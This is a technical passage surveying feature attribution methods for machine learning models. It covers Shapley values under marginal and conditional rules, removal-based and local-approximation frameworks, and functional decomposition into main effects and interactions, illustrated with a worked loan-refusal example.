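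This does no harm when the model is simply x₁, since the formula is the same everywhere. But training data don't constrain a flexible model's predictions in regions they don't cover. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on an outcome that depended only on x₁ plus noise, while x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the real data points, the forests' predictions hardly depended on x₂. Farther away, the predictions changed with x₂ too, and shuffling moved many points into that region, so x₂ appeared to matter.

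In a larger simulation with ten features, two correlated features ranked above three others with the same true effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking was correct, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

The forest does respond to x₂ in those regions, and an accurate description of it should include that response, as a defender of the marginal rule can point out. The response may matter to an engineer checking how the model would handle strange inputs, but it is a poor reason to give an applicant, because it describes how the model treats people who don't exist. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, makes the same criticism of marginal Shapley values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternatives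 that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

Users may not share this concern about impossible inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant of Shapley values the clearest of those they saw. That variant draws each missing feature separately, so it produces impossible inputs even more often than the ordinary marginal rule.

### Does the purpose decide?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world from the data. They ran an experiment for each purpose.

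For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults from LendingClub data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one at a time with the population average. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed because their model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the drop in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The experiment does confirm that the marginal rule answers this question, and that the conditional rule can lead an applicant to change features the model ignores.

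For the other purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because those values also give credit to correlated genes the lasso had dropped.

Chen and colleagues then got a similar benefit by using marginal values with an elastic net, a linear model that already spreads weight across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to prepare. So even a researcher who cares only about the data may do better by changing the model rather than the value function.

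Detecting hidden discrimination is a harder case for this division. A lender might exclude a protected characteristic from its model and still use it indirectly through correlated features. Conditional values can reveal this. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, the conditional rule still gave that feature credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such credit could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model takes the characteristic as an input. A conditional value can't distinguish direct use from correlation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis would also find the correlated features.

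Researchers haven't settled on one rule. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defends the conditional rule for studying which features carry information, but says the two rules estimate different quantities and neither is always better. Gnasso also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use the marginal rule by default. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same refusal may therefore be reporting different quantities, so readers need to know which rule each one used.

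### The removal framework

Choosing a value function is one part of designing an explanation method. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods work by removing features and observing the effect, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. These choices are independent, so any combination is possible, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new combinations.

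| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes each feature alone |
| LIME for images | Sets them to a default, such as grey pixels | One prediction | Fits an additive model |
| LIME for tables | Draws replacements that depend on the original values | One prediction | Fits an additive model |
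| SHAP | Conditional in the original definition, marginal in common software | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles them (marginal) | Loss over a whole dataset | Removes each feature alone |

The framework makes some disagreements easy to trace. Permutation importance measures how removing a feature changes the model's error, while SHAP measures how it changes the prediction. If a model relies on a useless feature, changing that feature changes its predictions, so SHAP assigns the feature importance. Removing it barely reduces accuracy on new data, so permutation importance assigns it almost none.

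The choices also affect each other. In the example where x₁ always equals x₂, removing one feature at a time (occlusion) gives (0.5, 0) under the marginal rule. Under the conditional rule it gives (0, 0), because the remaining feature reveals the value of the removed one, and an analyst would conclude that neither feature matters. Shapley values avoid this by also counting what each feature adds when the other is missing.

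Covert and colleagues found that LIME for tabular data doesn't completely remove a feature, because the result still depends on the original value. For example, when it removes a yes-or-no feature, it always replaces a yes with a no and a no with a yes.

Several kinds of explanation fall outside the framework. Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't work by removing features. Counterfactual examples show an applicant a changed application that would succeed, without scoring each feature. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline, but it also depends on inputs where every feature is partly changed, and a value function only covers features that are fully kept or fully removed. For the refused applicant, occlusion and Shapley values use the same zero baseline and differ only in the summary, so the framework can explain why their results differ. But it can't explain why Integrated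 Gradients attributes the refusal to debt while the Shapley value attributes it to late payments.

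## Attributions as local approximations of a model

The removal framework does not cover gradient-based methods. Han and colleagues found a description that covers both removal-based and gradient-based methods. They treat every attribution as a coefficient in a simple formula fitted to the model around one input. LIME was designed this way, but the description also fits Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, even though their inventors derived them from axioms.

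### The framework

To explain a prediction f(x) in this framework, someone makes four choices:

1. A class G of simple models. All eight methods in the framework use linear formulas with weights w₁, …, w_d.
2. A neighbourhood distribution Z, which produces random noise ξ.
3. An operation that combines the noise with the input to make an altered copy, x_ξ. The noise can be added to the features or can multiply them.
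4. A loss ℓ, which measures how badly the simple model g matches f on a copy.

The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss:

g* = argmin over g in G of E_ξ∼Z [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Han and colleagues accept a loss only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every copy. Their two losses are squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching, ‖∇_ξ f − ∇_ξ g‖², which compares their slopes and so determines the formula up to a constant.

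C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that adds noise to the input instead of removing features. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression.

| Method | Altered copies | Loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add normal noise whose width σ shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | How fast does the score change right here? |
| SmoothGrad | Add normal noise of width σ | Gradient matching | How fast does it change on average among similar inputs? |
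| C-LIME | Add normal noise of width σ | Squared error | Which linear formula best predicts the scores of similar inputs? |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply all features by one random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | How does the score build up as all features grow in proportion from zero? |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor squeezed towards 1 | Gradient matching | What does a small percentage change in each feature do? |
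| LIME | Set random features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | Squared error | Which features predict the score by being present, when most of the others are? |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | How should the whole difference from the baseline be shared out? |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Squared error on the drop in score | What does the score lose without this feature? |

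Zero is the baseline throughout. *GLIME* (2023) similarly connects LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the gradient by changing how the copies are sampled.

### Deriving three of the methods

SmoothGrad is the easiest. A linear formula has the same slopes w everywhere, so the gradient-matching loss is

E ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

The mean of a collection of vectors is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to them. The best w is therefore E[∇f(x + ξ)], the average gradient over noisy copies of x, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. For the refused applicant at (1, 2), this gives (5 + σ², 4), which approaches the plain gradient, (5, 4), as σ shrinks to zero.

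C-LIME uses the same copies but fits a linear model to f's outputs on them. The best-fitting weights are E[f(x + ξ)·ξ]/σ², and Stein's lemma implies that these equal the average gradient when the noise is normal. The two methods therefore give the same attributions if they use enough copies.

For Integrated Gradients, the copies lie on the straight line from zero to the applicant, and the slopes are taken with respect to the multipliers. A small increase in the multiplier on feature i moves that feature by xᵢ times as much, so the slope is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. The best weight is again the mean:

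wᵢ = xᵢ · E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ at ξx ], with ξ uniform between 0 and 1

This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a zero baseline, and it gives the applicant attributions of (7/3, 8/3), as before. For this to hold, every feature in a copy must have the same multiplier. In the paper's appendix, the noise is a vector. If its entries varied independently, the copies would fill the rectangle between baseline and applicant, and the attributions would be (7/3, 2), which don't add up to 5.

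KernelSHAP takes more work. Its squared error gives a copy that keeps k of the d features the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d. The formula must therefore match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input, so the coefficients sum to the difference between the two predictions.
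2. Now move a little credit from feature j to feature i. The sum stays the same, and so does the formula's output for any copy that keeps both features or neither. Only copies that keep exactly one of them matter. Setting the change in the loss to zero shows that wᵢ − wⱼ is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all sets T that contain neither feature, with weights proportional to π(|T| + 1).
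3. With the kernel filled in, each set T gets the weight |T|!·(d − |T| − 2)!/(d − 1)!. Subtracting Shapley's formula for j from his formula for i gives exactly the same weights. The coefficients therefore have the same sum and the same differences as the Shapley values, so they are the Shapley values.

In the lender's model, the coefficients must sum to 5. Late payments alone score 1 and debt alone scores 0, so the coefficients must differ by 1. The only solution is 3 for late payments and 2 for debt.

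### How well "approximation" describes them

The derivations are correct, but some of these methods approximate the model only loosely. KernelSHAP's formula for the applicant predicts a score of 3 for someone with only the late payments and 2 for someone with only the debt, but the true scores are 1 and 0. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that the fit is "instrumental rather than predictive", because Lundberg and Lee chose the kernel to produce the Shapley values, not to be accurate on nearby inputs. Koriche and colleagues add that copies with features blanked out aren't really neighbours of the input.

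Occlusion is further from being an approximation of the model. Its formula predicts drops in the score instead of the score itself, and it has one coefficient for each copy, so its loss is always zero. By the framework's rule, a loss of zero should mean that the formula and the model agree on the copies. But the coefficient for late payments is 5, while the copy that keeps only late payments scores 1.

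Han and colleagues are also inconsistent about the inputs to f and g. They require both to take the same inputs, and they say LIME's original algorithm breaks this rule on continuous data. But in their derivations of the five methods that multiply features by noise, g takes the multipliers ξ and f takes the altered input. This inconsistency matters for their advice on which method to choose.

### The no free lunch theorem

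If each method fits a different neighbourhood, a formula that works in one may fail in another. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem, named after results in learning theory and optimisation. It uses a measure of how far the model is from being simple:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs z of the loss of g at z ]

Each simple formula in G has a maximum loss when it approximates the model f, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these maximums. The theorem is that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of x, then there is another neighbourhood in which its maximum loss is at least d(f, G).

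The proof builds the second neighbourhood:

1. Among all possible inputs, find the one where g* has its largest loss. Call it z.
2. Draw the new copies evenly from the straight line between x and z, so that z is included.
3. The maximum loss on this line is the worst loss g* has anywhere. No formula in G has a worst loss below d(f, G), so neither does g*.

Suppose the lender's inputs are limited to late payments between 0 and 1 and debt between 0 and 2, and loss is the absolute error. The best linear formula with a constant term then has a maximum error of about 1.07 points. The gradient at the applicant's position gives the formula 5x₁ + 4x₂ − 8, which is exact for the applicant and very accurate close by. Its largest error is 8, at the baseline, where it predicts −8 and the true score is 0. The gradient formula therefore approximates the model poorly on the line from the applicant to the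 baseline, which is the neighbourhood that Integrated Gradients uses.

The one exception is a model that is itself in the simple class, for which d(f, G) and the theorem's lower bound on the loss are both zero. A linear model can serve as its own explanation in every neighbourhood.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof never uses the assumption that g* is accurate in the first neighbourhood, so the conclusion holds for every formula in G. That conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of d(f, G). The theorem doesn't show that improving an explanation in one neighbourhood makes it worse in another.

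It also concerns the maximum loss. Most users would care more about the average loss, which *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan et al., 2020) uses to measure the quality of a local explanation. On the line from applicant to baseline, the gradient's formula has a maximum error of 8 but an average error of 3. In other cases the bad input could be so rare that it barely affects the average. Putting nearly all the copies next to the bad input could raise the average, but then few of them would be near the applicant.

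That points to a bigger gap in the theorem, which doesn't limit how far away the bad neighbourhood can be. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a tenth of the debt would help has no reason to care that the explanation fails for people with no debt. The worst input might even be impossible, like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example.

The result also has two technical problems. First, Han and colleagues say it applies equally to discrete inputs, but their proof uses a straight line, and no input lies halfway between owning a home and renting one. A neighbourhood containing only x and z would fix this. Second, if late payments and debt have no upper limit, every linear formula has unlimited error on the lender's model, so there is no worst input. This is why the example above needed a bounded range.

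The definitions still seem to me to support the practical conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood, but the theorem doesn't help anyone choose which neighbourhood to use.

Li and colleagues warn that normally distributed noise ignores the correlations between features, so a formula fitted to noisy copies can end up fitted largely to unrealistic inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises anyone who fits a local formula to define the region where it is valid and to report how they sampled the copies. Sarpong and Commey list the neighbourhood among five choices that a study should disclose. Disclosure doesn't guarantee a good fit, though, and an explanation can still mislead inside the region its user cares about, as a later theorem shows.

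### Recovering a linear model

To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a test they call model recovery. A method passes if, whenever the model is in the simple class, some setting of the method's noise makes the explanation equal the model.

Suppose the lender replaced its score with 3x₁ + 2x₂. For the same applicant at (1, 2), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights (3, 2) and pass. The five methods that multiply features by noise return the weights times the inputs, (3, 4), and fail. The two groups also disagree about the top feature, even though the model is linear and has no interactions to divide among the features.

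Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, where g takes the multipliers instead of the altered input. If g takes the altered input, both methods pass: gradient times input becomes the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients becomes the average slope along the line, without the final multiplication by xᵢ. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend either these modified versions or the methods that add noise.

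Whether the original versions are defective depends on what the numbers are for. The weights (3, 2) give the effect of one more unit of each feature. The products (3, 4) give the part of the score that would disappear if each feature went to zero, and they sum to the full score of 7. Anyone who knows the applicant's data can convert one into the other, except where a feature is zero. The modification also has drawbacks. On the lender's original model, the modified Integrated Gradients gives (7/3, 4/3), which is no longer complete and changes with the units of debt. Model recovery favours the weights over the products, but it doesn't show that asking for the products is illegitimate.

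The test is more persuasive when information is actually lost. For example, a model might add up terms of the form sin(wᵢxᵢ), with an input where every wᵢxᵢ is a multiple of π. Each term is then zero whether its feature is kept or removed, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion give every feature an attribution of zero, however strongly the model oscillates between those two values of the feature. Han and colleagues therefore recommend these three methods only for yes-or-no features. For other discrete features, such as a count of late payments, they consider none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one with discrete noise.

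### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested these ideas on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 rows and 20 features describing countries, and the task is to predict life expectancy. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 home equity credit applications with 24 features, and the task is to predict whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, then explained predictions for 100 random test points.

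The first experiment compared the outputs of standard software for seven of the methods with those of versions fitted through the framework. Each method's output was closest to that of its own counterpart, which supports the derivations. The second experiment confirmed model recovery on the regressions. SmoothGrad and the gradient returned the weights, and the other methods returned the weights times the inputs.

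The third experiment compared how well the methods identify unimportant features. Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with less change indicating a better method. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added normal noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The same reversal occurred when they altered the top-ranked features, and it held across datasets and models.

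Simple arithmetic explains much of this. In the linear score 3x₁ + 2x₂, setting the applicant's debt to zero removes 4 points and setting late payments to zero removes 3, so debt matters more by that test. But noise in late payments moves the score more than the same amount of noise in debt, because late payments have the larger weight. The neural networks were only slightly more accurate than the regressions (75% against 74% on the credit data), so the relationships they learned may also have been close to linear. The experiment illustrates how tests depend on neighbourhoods, but it is weak evidence about strongly nonlinear models.

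Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) independently support the reversal in *Back to the Baseline*. They studied the deletion test, which replaces an image's most important pixels first and measures how fast the model's score falls. For linear models, they prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal when pixels are replaced with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds uniform noise. When they tested more than 15 attribution methods on a large image classifier, using over 2,000 images, the ranking again depended heavily on the replacement. The reverse test, which inserts important pixels into a blank image, gave steadier rankings, but this is not very reassuring because about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data.

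A benchmark that ranks one method as the most faithful therefore depends on a choice of neighbourhood, and that choice makes a certain kind of method likely to score best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this by scoring methods under two kinds of alteration.

### Methods outside the framework, and extensions

Several popular methods are not local approximations of the model's function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance, because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. A formula fitted to the model's outputs or gradients would give both networks the same attributions. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass backwards through a network, also fails implementation invariance, and earlier theory suggests that its results hardly depend on the model.

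Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which uses a network's late layers to highlight regions of an image, arguing that such methods can be independent of the model. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) gives another reason to treat Grad-CAM separately, which is that it isn't additive because its last step sets negative values to zero. *GRALIS* offers a rival framework that combines Shapley weights, a locality kernel and Integrated Gradients in one estimator. Fanale acknowledges that neither extreme of the locality setting reproduces KernelSHAP or LIME. In a small example, the estimator's attributions sum to 8.5, but the difference to be explained is 11.

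*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead begins by defining attributions for very simple functions, which are constant inside a box and zero outside, and then builds other models from many such boxes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, hypothesize but don't prove that local approximation might also cover methods that credit a prediction to training examples or to parts of a network.

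The most developed extension, by Koriche and colleagues, makes the size of the neighbourhood an explicit setting. They convert each feature to a yes-or-no condition and make a copy less likely the more conditions it changes, at a rate c that the user picks. The formula must reproduce the prediction exactly and use at most k conditions. In one example, a borrower's interest rate of 8% breaks down into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

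Koriche and colleagues judge a formula by its relevance error, which is the average squared difference between the model's output for the borrower and its outputs for all the inputs to which the formula assigns the same total. They prove that this error is at most (1 + e^(−c))^k times the formula's squared error over the neighbourhood. With two conditions (k = 2), the factor is 4 when all copies are equally likely (c = 0) and about 1.1 when c = 3. For the same squared error, the bound on relevance error is therefore lower in a tight neighbourhood than in a wide one. In their experiments, the formulas had lower relevance error than LIME's, although LIME sometimes had lower squared error because it doesn't have to reproduce the prediction. The user still has to decide how local the explanation should be.

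## Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

Four of the refused applicant's 5 points come from the product x₁·x₂², and most of the disagreement in the lender's example is about those 4 points. Functional decomposition extends this kind of accounting to any model. It writes the model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each group of features:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f_{1…d}(x)

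Each term depends only on the features in its subscript. Statisticians call such decompositions functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) and have used them since Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948. Many attribution methods are different ways of dividing the same terms among the features.

### Computing the terms

The terms come from a value function v(S). The constant is v(∅), the output when nothing is known. Every other term is the part of v(S) that the smaller terms don't account for:

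f_S = v(S) − Σ_{T ⊂ S} f_T

where T runs over the sets strictly inside S, including the empty one. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a direct version:

f_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v(T)

Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends. They are also the coefficients c_T from Shapley's uniqueness proof. For the lender's model with a zero baseline, the constant is 0, the main effects are x₁ and 0, and the interaction is x₁·x₂². At the applicant's position, the main effects are 1 and 0, and the interaction is 4.

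A different value function gives a different decomposition of the same model. Suppose the lender fills in unknown features from its customer data, where late payments average 0.5, squared debt averages 1, and the two are independent. The average score is then 0.5 + 0.5·1 = 1. If the lender knows only the applicant's late payments, the average is 2, so late payments have a main effect of 1. If it knows only the debt, the average is 0.5 + 0.5·4 = 2.5, so debt has a main effect of 1.5. The interaction is the remaining 1.5.

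Debt had no main effect when the baseline was a person without late payments, because it was multiplied by zero. The average customer has some late payments, so debt has a main effect when that customer is the baseline. Splitting the new interaction equally gives 1.75 for late payments and 2.25 for debt, which makes debt the main reason for the refusal.

The model alone therefore doesn't determine how much of a prediction is interaction, though it does determine which features must interact. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that every function has a unique smallest list of feature groups that any decomposition needs. For x₁ + x₂·x₃, the list contains x₁ alone and the pair x₂ and x₃. For the lender's model, it contains late payments and debt as a pair, whatever the baseline.

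Some decompositions add interactions that aren't on this list. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and the data always have x₁ = x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the conditional rule, the prediction at (1, 1) splits into a constant of 0.5, a main effect of 0.5 for each feature, and an interaction of −0.5. The formula contains no interaction, but the negative term appears because the two features carry the same information, which the main effects count twice.

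Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the correspondence also works in reverse. For any decomposition, if v(S) is defined as the sum of all the terms whose features lie inside S, the recursive formula returns that decomposition. Choosing a value function is therefore equivalent to choosing a decomposition. Gevaert and Saeys extend the connection beyond Shapley values to all methods, including occlusion and permutation importance, whose attributions are weighted sums of measurements of the model's behavior after features are removed.

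### The Shapley value as a sum of shares

The central identity is that a feature's Shapley value equals its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it joins:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ · Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ · Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) · f_{1…d}

The uniqueness proof derived these shares from Shapley's axioms. They also follow directly from averaging over orders:

1. By the recursive formula, v(S) is the sum of all the terms whose features lie inside S. As features become known one at a time, the term f_T joins the total when the last member of T arrives.
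2. The Shapley value credits each feature with the change at its own turn. In any one order, the last member of T therefore gets all of f_T.
3. Across all orders, each member of T comes last equally often, so each gets f_T/|T| on average. The constant is there from the start, and no feature gets any of it.

For the applicant, this gives (3, 2) as before. The identity holds for every value function. Bordt and von Luxburg trace it to a 1997 game theory paper by Michel Grabisch and list several later rediscoveries. Herren and colleagues caution that the terms are classical functional ANOVA effects only if the features are independent.

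The identity also shows that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out. The model 3x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but it gives the applicant the same score of 5 and the same Shapley values of 3 and 2 as the lender's real model. If the applicant pays off half the debt, the score falls to 4 under 3x₁ + x₂ and the lender still refuses the loan, whereas it falls to 2 under the real model and the lender approves it.

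### One interaction, five treatments

Fumagalli and colleagues compare the Shapley value with two simpler quantities:

- The pure effect, v({i}) − v(∅), is what a feature adds when nothing else is known. It equals the main effect.
- The full effect, v(all) − v(all except i), is what the prediction loses when only that feature is missing. It equals the main effect plus the whole of every interaction the feature joins.

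They call the Shapley value a partial effect, since it includes part of each interaction. With a single baseline, occlusion computes the full effect. For the applicant, the pure effects are (1, 0), the Shapley values are (3, 2) and the full effects are (5, 4). The three answers differ only in how many times they count the 4-point interaction (zero, one or two), so their sums are 1, 5 and 9.

All three rank late payments first. With two features, the order is always the same because each method adds the same amount to both main effects. With three features, the order can differ. For 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 4·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the pure effects are (2, 1, 1) and the Shapley values are (2, 3, 3), so x₁ ranks first by pure effects but last by Shapley values.

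Integrated Gradients needs a finer breakdown. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use the Taylor series, which writes a smooth model as a sum of products of powers of the features' differences from the baseline. They prove that the products involving exactly the features in S add up to the interaction f_S under the baseline rule. The Shapley value uses only these totals, whereas Integrated Gradients splits each product according to its exponents.

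| Method | Late payments' share of the 4 points | Debt's share | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 8/3 | (7/3, 8/3) |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | (5, 4) |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | (5, 8) |

Gradient times input gives each feature the product multiplied by that feature's exponent, because differentiating a power brings down its exponent as a factor. Deng and colleagues instead describe the method as keeping one first-order Taylor term for each feature. That description fits the linear model that the method implicitly substitutes for f, but not the lender's series around the baseline, where the first-order terms are 1 and 0 and the method gives 5 and 8.

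Deng and colleagues then propose three principles for a faithful method. It should cover nearly all of the model's Taylor series, give no part of a term to features outside that term, and distribute each term exactly once. They illustrate these with a classifier that recognises study rooms using the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3. Occlusion gives the book 3 + 2, but it also gives the same 2 points to the desk and again to the lamp, which breaks the third principle. Deep Taylor and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation break the second.

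Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all three principles, so we can't use the principles to decide whether late payments or debt is the main reason for the refusal. The third principle is also a form of completeness applied to each term, so anyone who doubts that contributions should add up will doubt it too.

The experimental support is narrow. Deng and colleagues tested seven of the fourteen methods on polynomials and a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. The reformulated attributions came within 2.7% of the actual ones. But they made each baseline by adding random noise to the input, and a second-order Taylor series is likely to fit well over short distances. Networks built from functions with kinks have no ordinary Taylor series, so the theory applies only to smooth substitutes for them.

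### Effects that cancel

An equal share of a negative interaction can cancel a main effect. For f = x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the main effects of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and the interaction is −2. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, although the model uses x₁. x₁ raises the score by 1 when x₂ is absent (its pure effect) and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is present (its full effect), and the Shapley value is the average of the two. Integrated Gradients also gives x₁ zero, because both exponents in the product are 1, so it also splits the interaction equally.

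Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give a similar case with correlated features. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlation is 0.3. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the marginal rule gives x₁ a main effect of 0.4, and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. They call this misleading, and argue that with correlated features an explanation of one prediction can't be meaningful unless it lists the interactions.

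That seems too strong as a general rule. A zero is a correct average over the two orders, so it doesn't mislead a user who wants that average, only one who reads it as "this feature doesn't matter". Averages over many people can hide the same problem, because analysts usually rank features by the average absolute SHAP value, which shrinks when terms cancel within each person. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each term before adding the shares.

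They also connect the decomposition to partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies while the others keep their usual distribution. Under the marginal rule, such a plot is the constant plus the feature's main effect. In the customer-data version of the lender's example, the plot for late payments has a height of 1 + 1 = 2 at the applicant's value. The plot does not show interactions beyond their effect on this average.

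The separate terms are useful when a model includes a protected characteristic such as gender, because deleting every term that contains gender leaves the model's average over gender. Hiabu and colleagues show that this removes both direct and indirect use of the protected features in a causal diagram where they influence the other features but not the reverse. SHAP values don't allow this correction because they mix the gender terms into the scores of other features.

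### A grid of methods

Fumagalli and colleagues organise existing methods by how much the explanation reflects the distribution of the data and how much it reflects interactions.

| | Pure: no interactions | Partial: a share of each | Full: all of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | ArchAttribute, for groups of features | Shapley value with one baseline | Occlusion |
| **Marginal** | Partial dependence plot | SHAP in common software | Permutation importance |
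| **Conditional** | M-plot, the conditional version of partial dependence | SHAP as first defined | Conditional feature importance |

The grid places methods side by side even if they explain different things, as occlusion and permutation importance do. For a group of features, a pure effect also includes the interactions inside the group. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore give users four questions to answer before choosing a method:

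1. Is the explanation for one prediction or for the model's general behaviour?
2. Should it score single features, the joint influence of groups, or only the interactions within groups?
3. Should it reflect the data distribution not at all beyond the baseline, partially or fully?
4. Should interactions count not at all, partially or fully?

For the refused applicant, the first two questions are easy to answer: one prediction and single features. The others are harder, and the lender still has to answer them. Using the framework requires the lender to state what a number means before quoting it.

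Fumagalli and colleagues tested the grid on artificial data with four features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target was 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃, so x₄ was irrelevant. They fitted a model with the same terms and explained its prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1), with the correlation between every pair of features set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

With no correlation, the three distributions gave matching results. The formula implies pure effects of 2 for each of the first three features, Shapley values of about 2.83, 2.83 and 2.33, and full effects of 4, 4 and 3. As the correlation rose, the baseline results stayed the same and the marginal results changed somewhat, mainly in the pure effects.

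At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional results changed completely, and all four features had similarly high pure effects. The true formula gives the irrelevant x₄ a pure effect of about 6.4, almost as much as the 6.5 of each real feature, because knowing x₄ nearly reveals the others. Full effects almost vanished, with that of x₁ falling from 4 to about 0.14, because the other three features nearly reveal x₁ when it is missing. A reader who saw only one of the two measures would therefore conclude either that every feature matters (from the pure effects) or that none does (from the full effects).

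In a more natural example, Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 when all the words were removed. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, yet its Shapley value and full effect were positive. Its interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strongly positive, which makes sense for a word that reverses the direction of a sentence. A single score for "but" does not show these interactions, and its sign depends on the column of the grid.

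The same approach works for a whole dataset. In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions, but its full effect was strong, mostly because of interactions with latitude and longitude.

### Scoring groups as well as single features

An explanation can report some interactions separately instead of absorbing them into single-feature scores. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, and n = d gives the full decomposition. For the applicant, n = 2 is enough to give the full decomposition: 1 for late payments, 0 for debt and 4 for the pair.

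Their main result concerns generalized additive models, which are sums of functions that each use only a few features. If a model has no interactions among more than n features, n-Shapley values under the marginal rule recover the terms of its decomposition exactly. For n = 1, this means ordinary SHAP values recover any sum of one-feature functions, however curved those functions are and however strongly the features depend on each other. In a test with a travel dataset, SHAP values computed by standard software fell almost exactly on the curve the model had learned. Apart from estimation error, any scatter around the curve in a plot of SHAP values against a feature comes from interactions.

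Under the conditional rule, recovery requires independent features, as the earlier example of f = x₁ shows.

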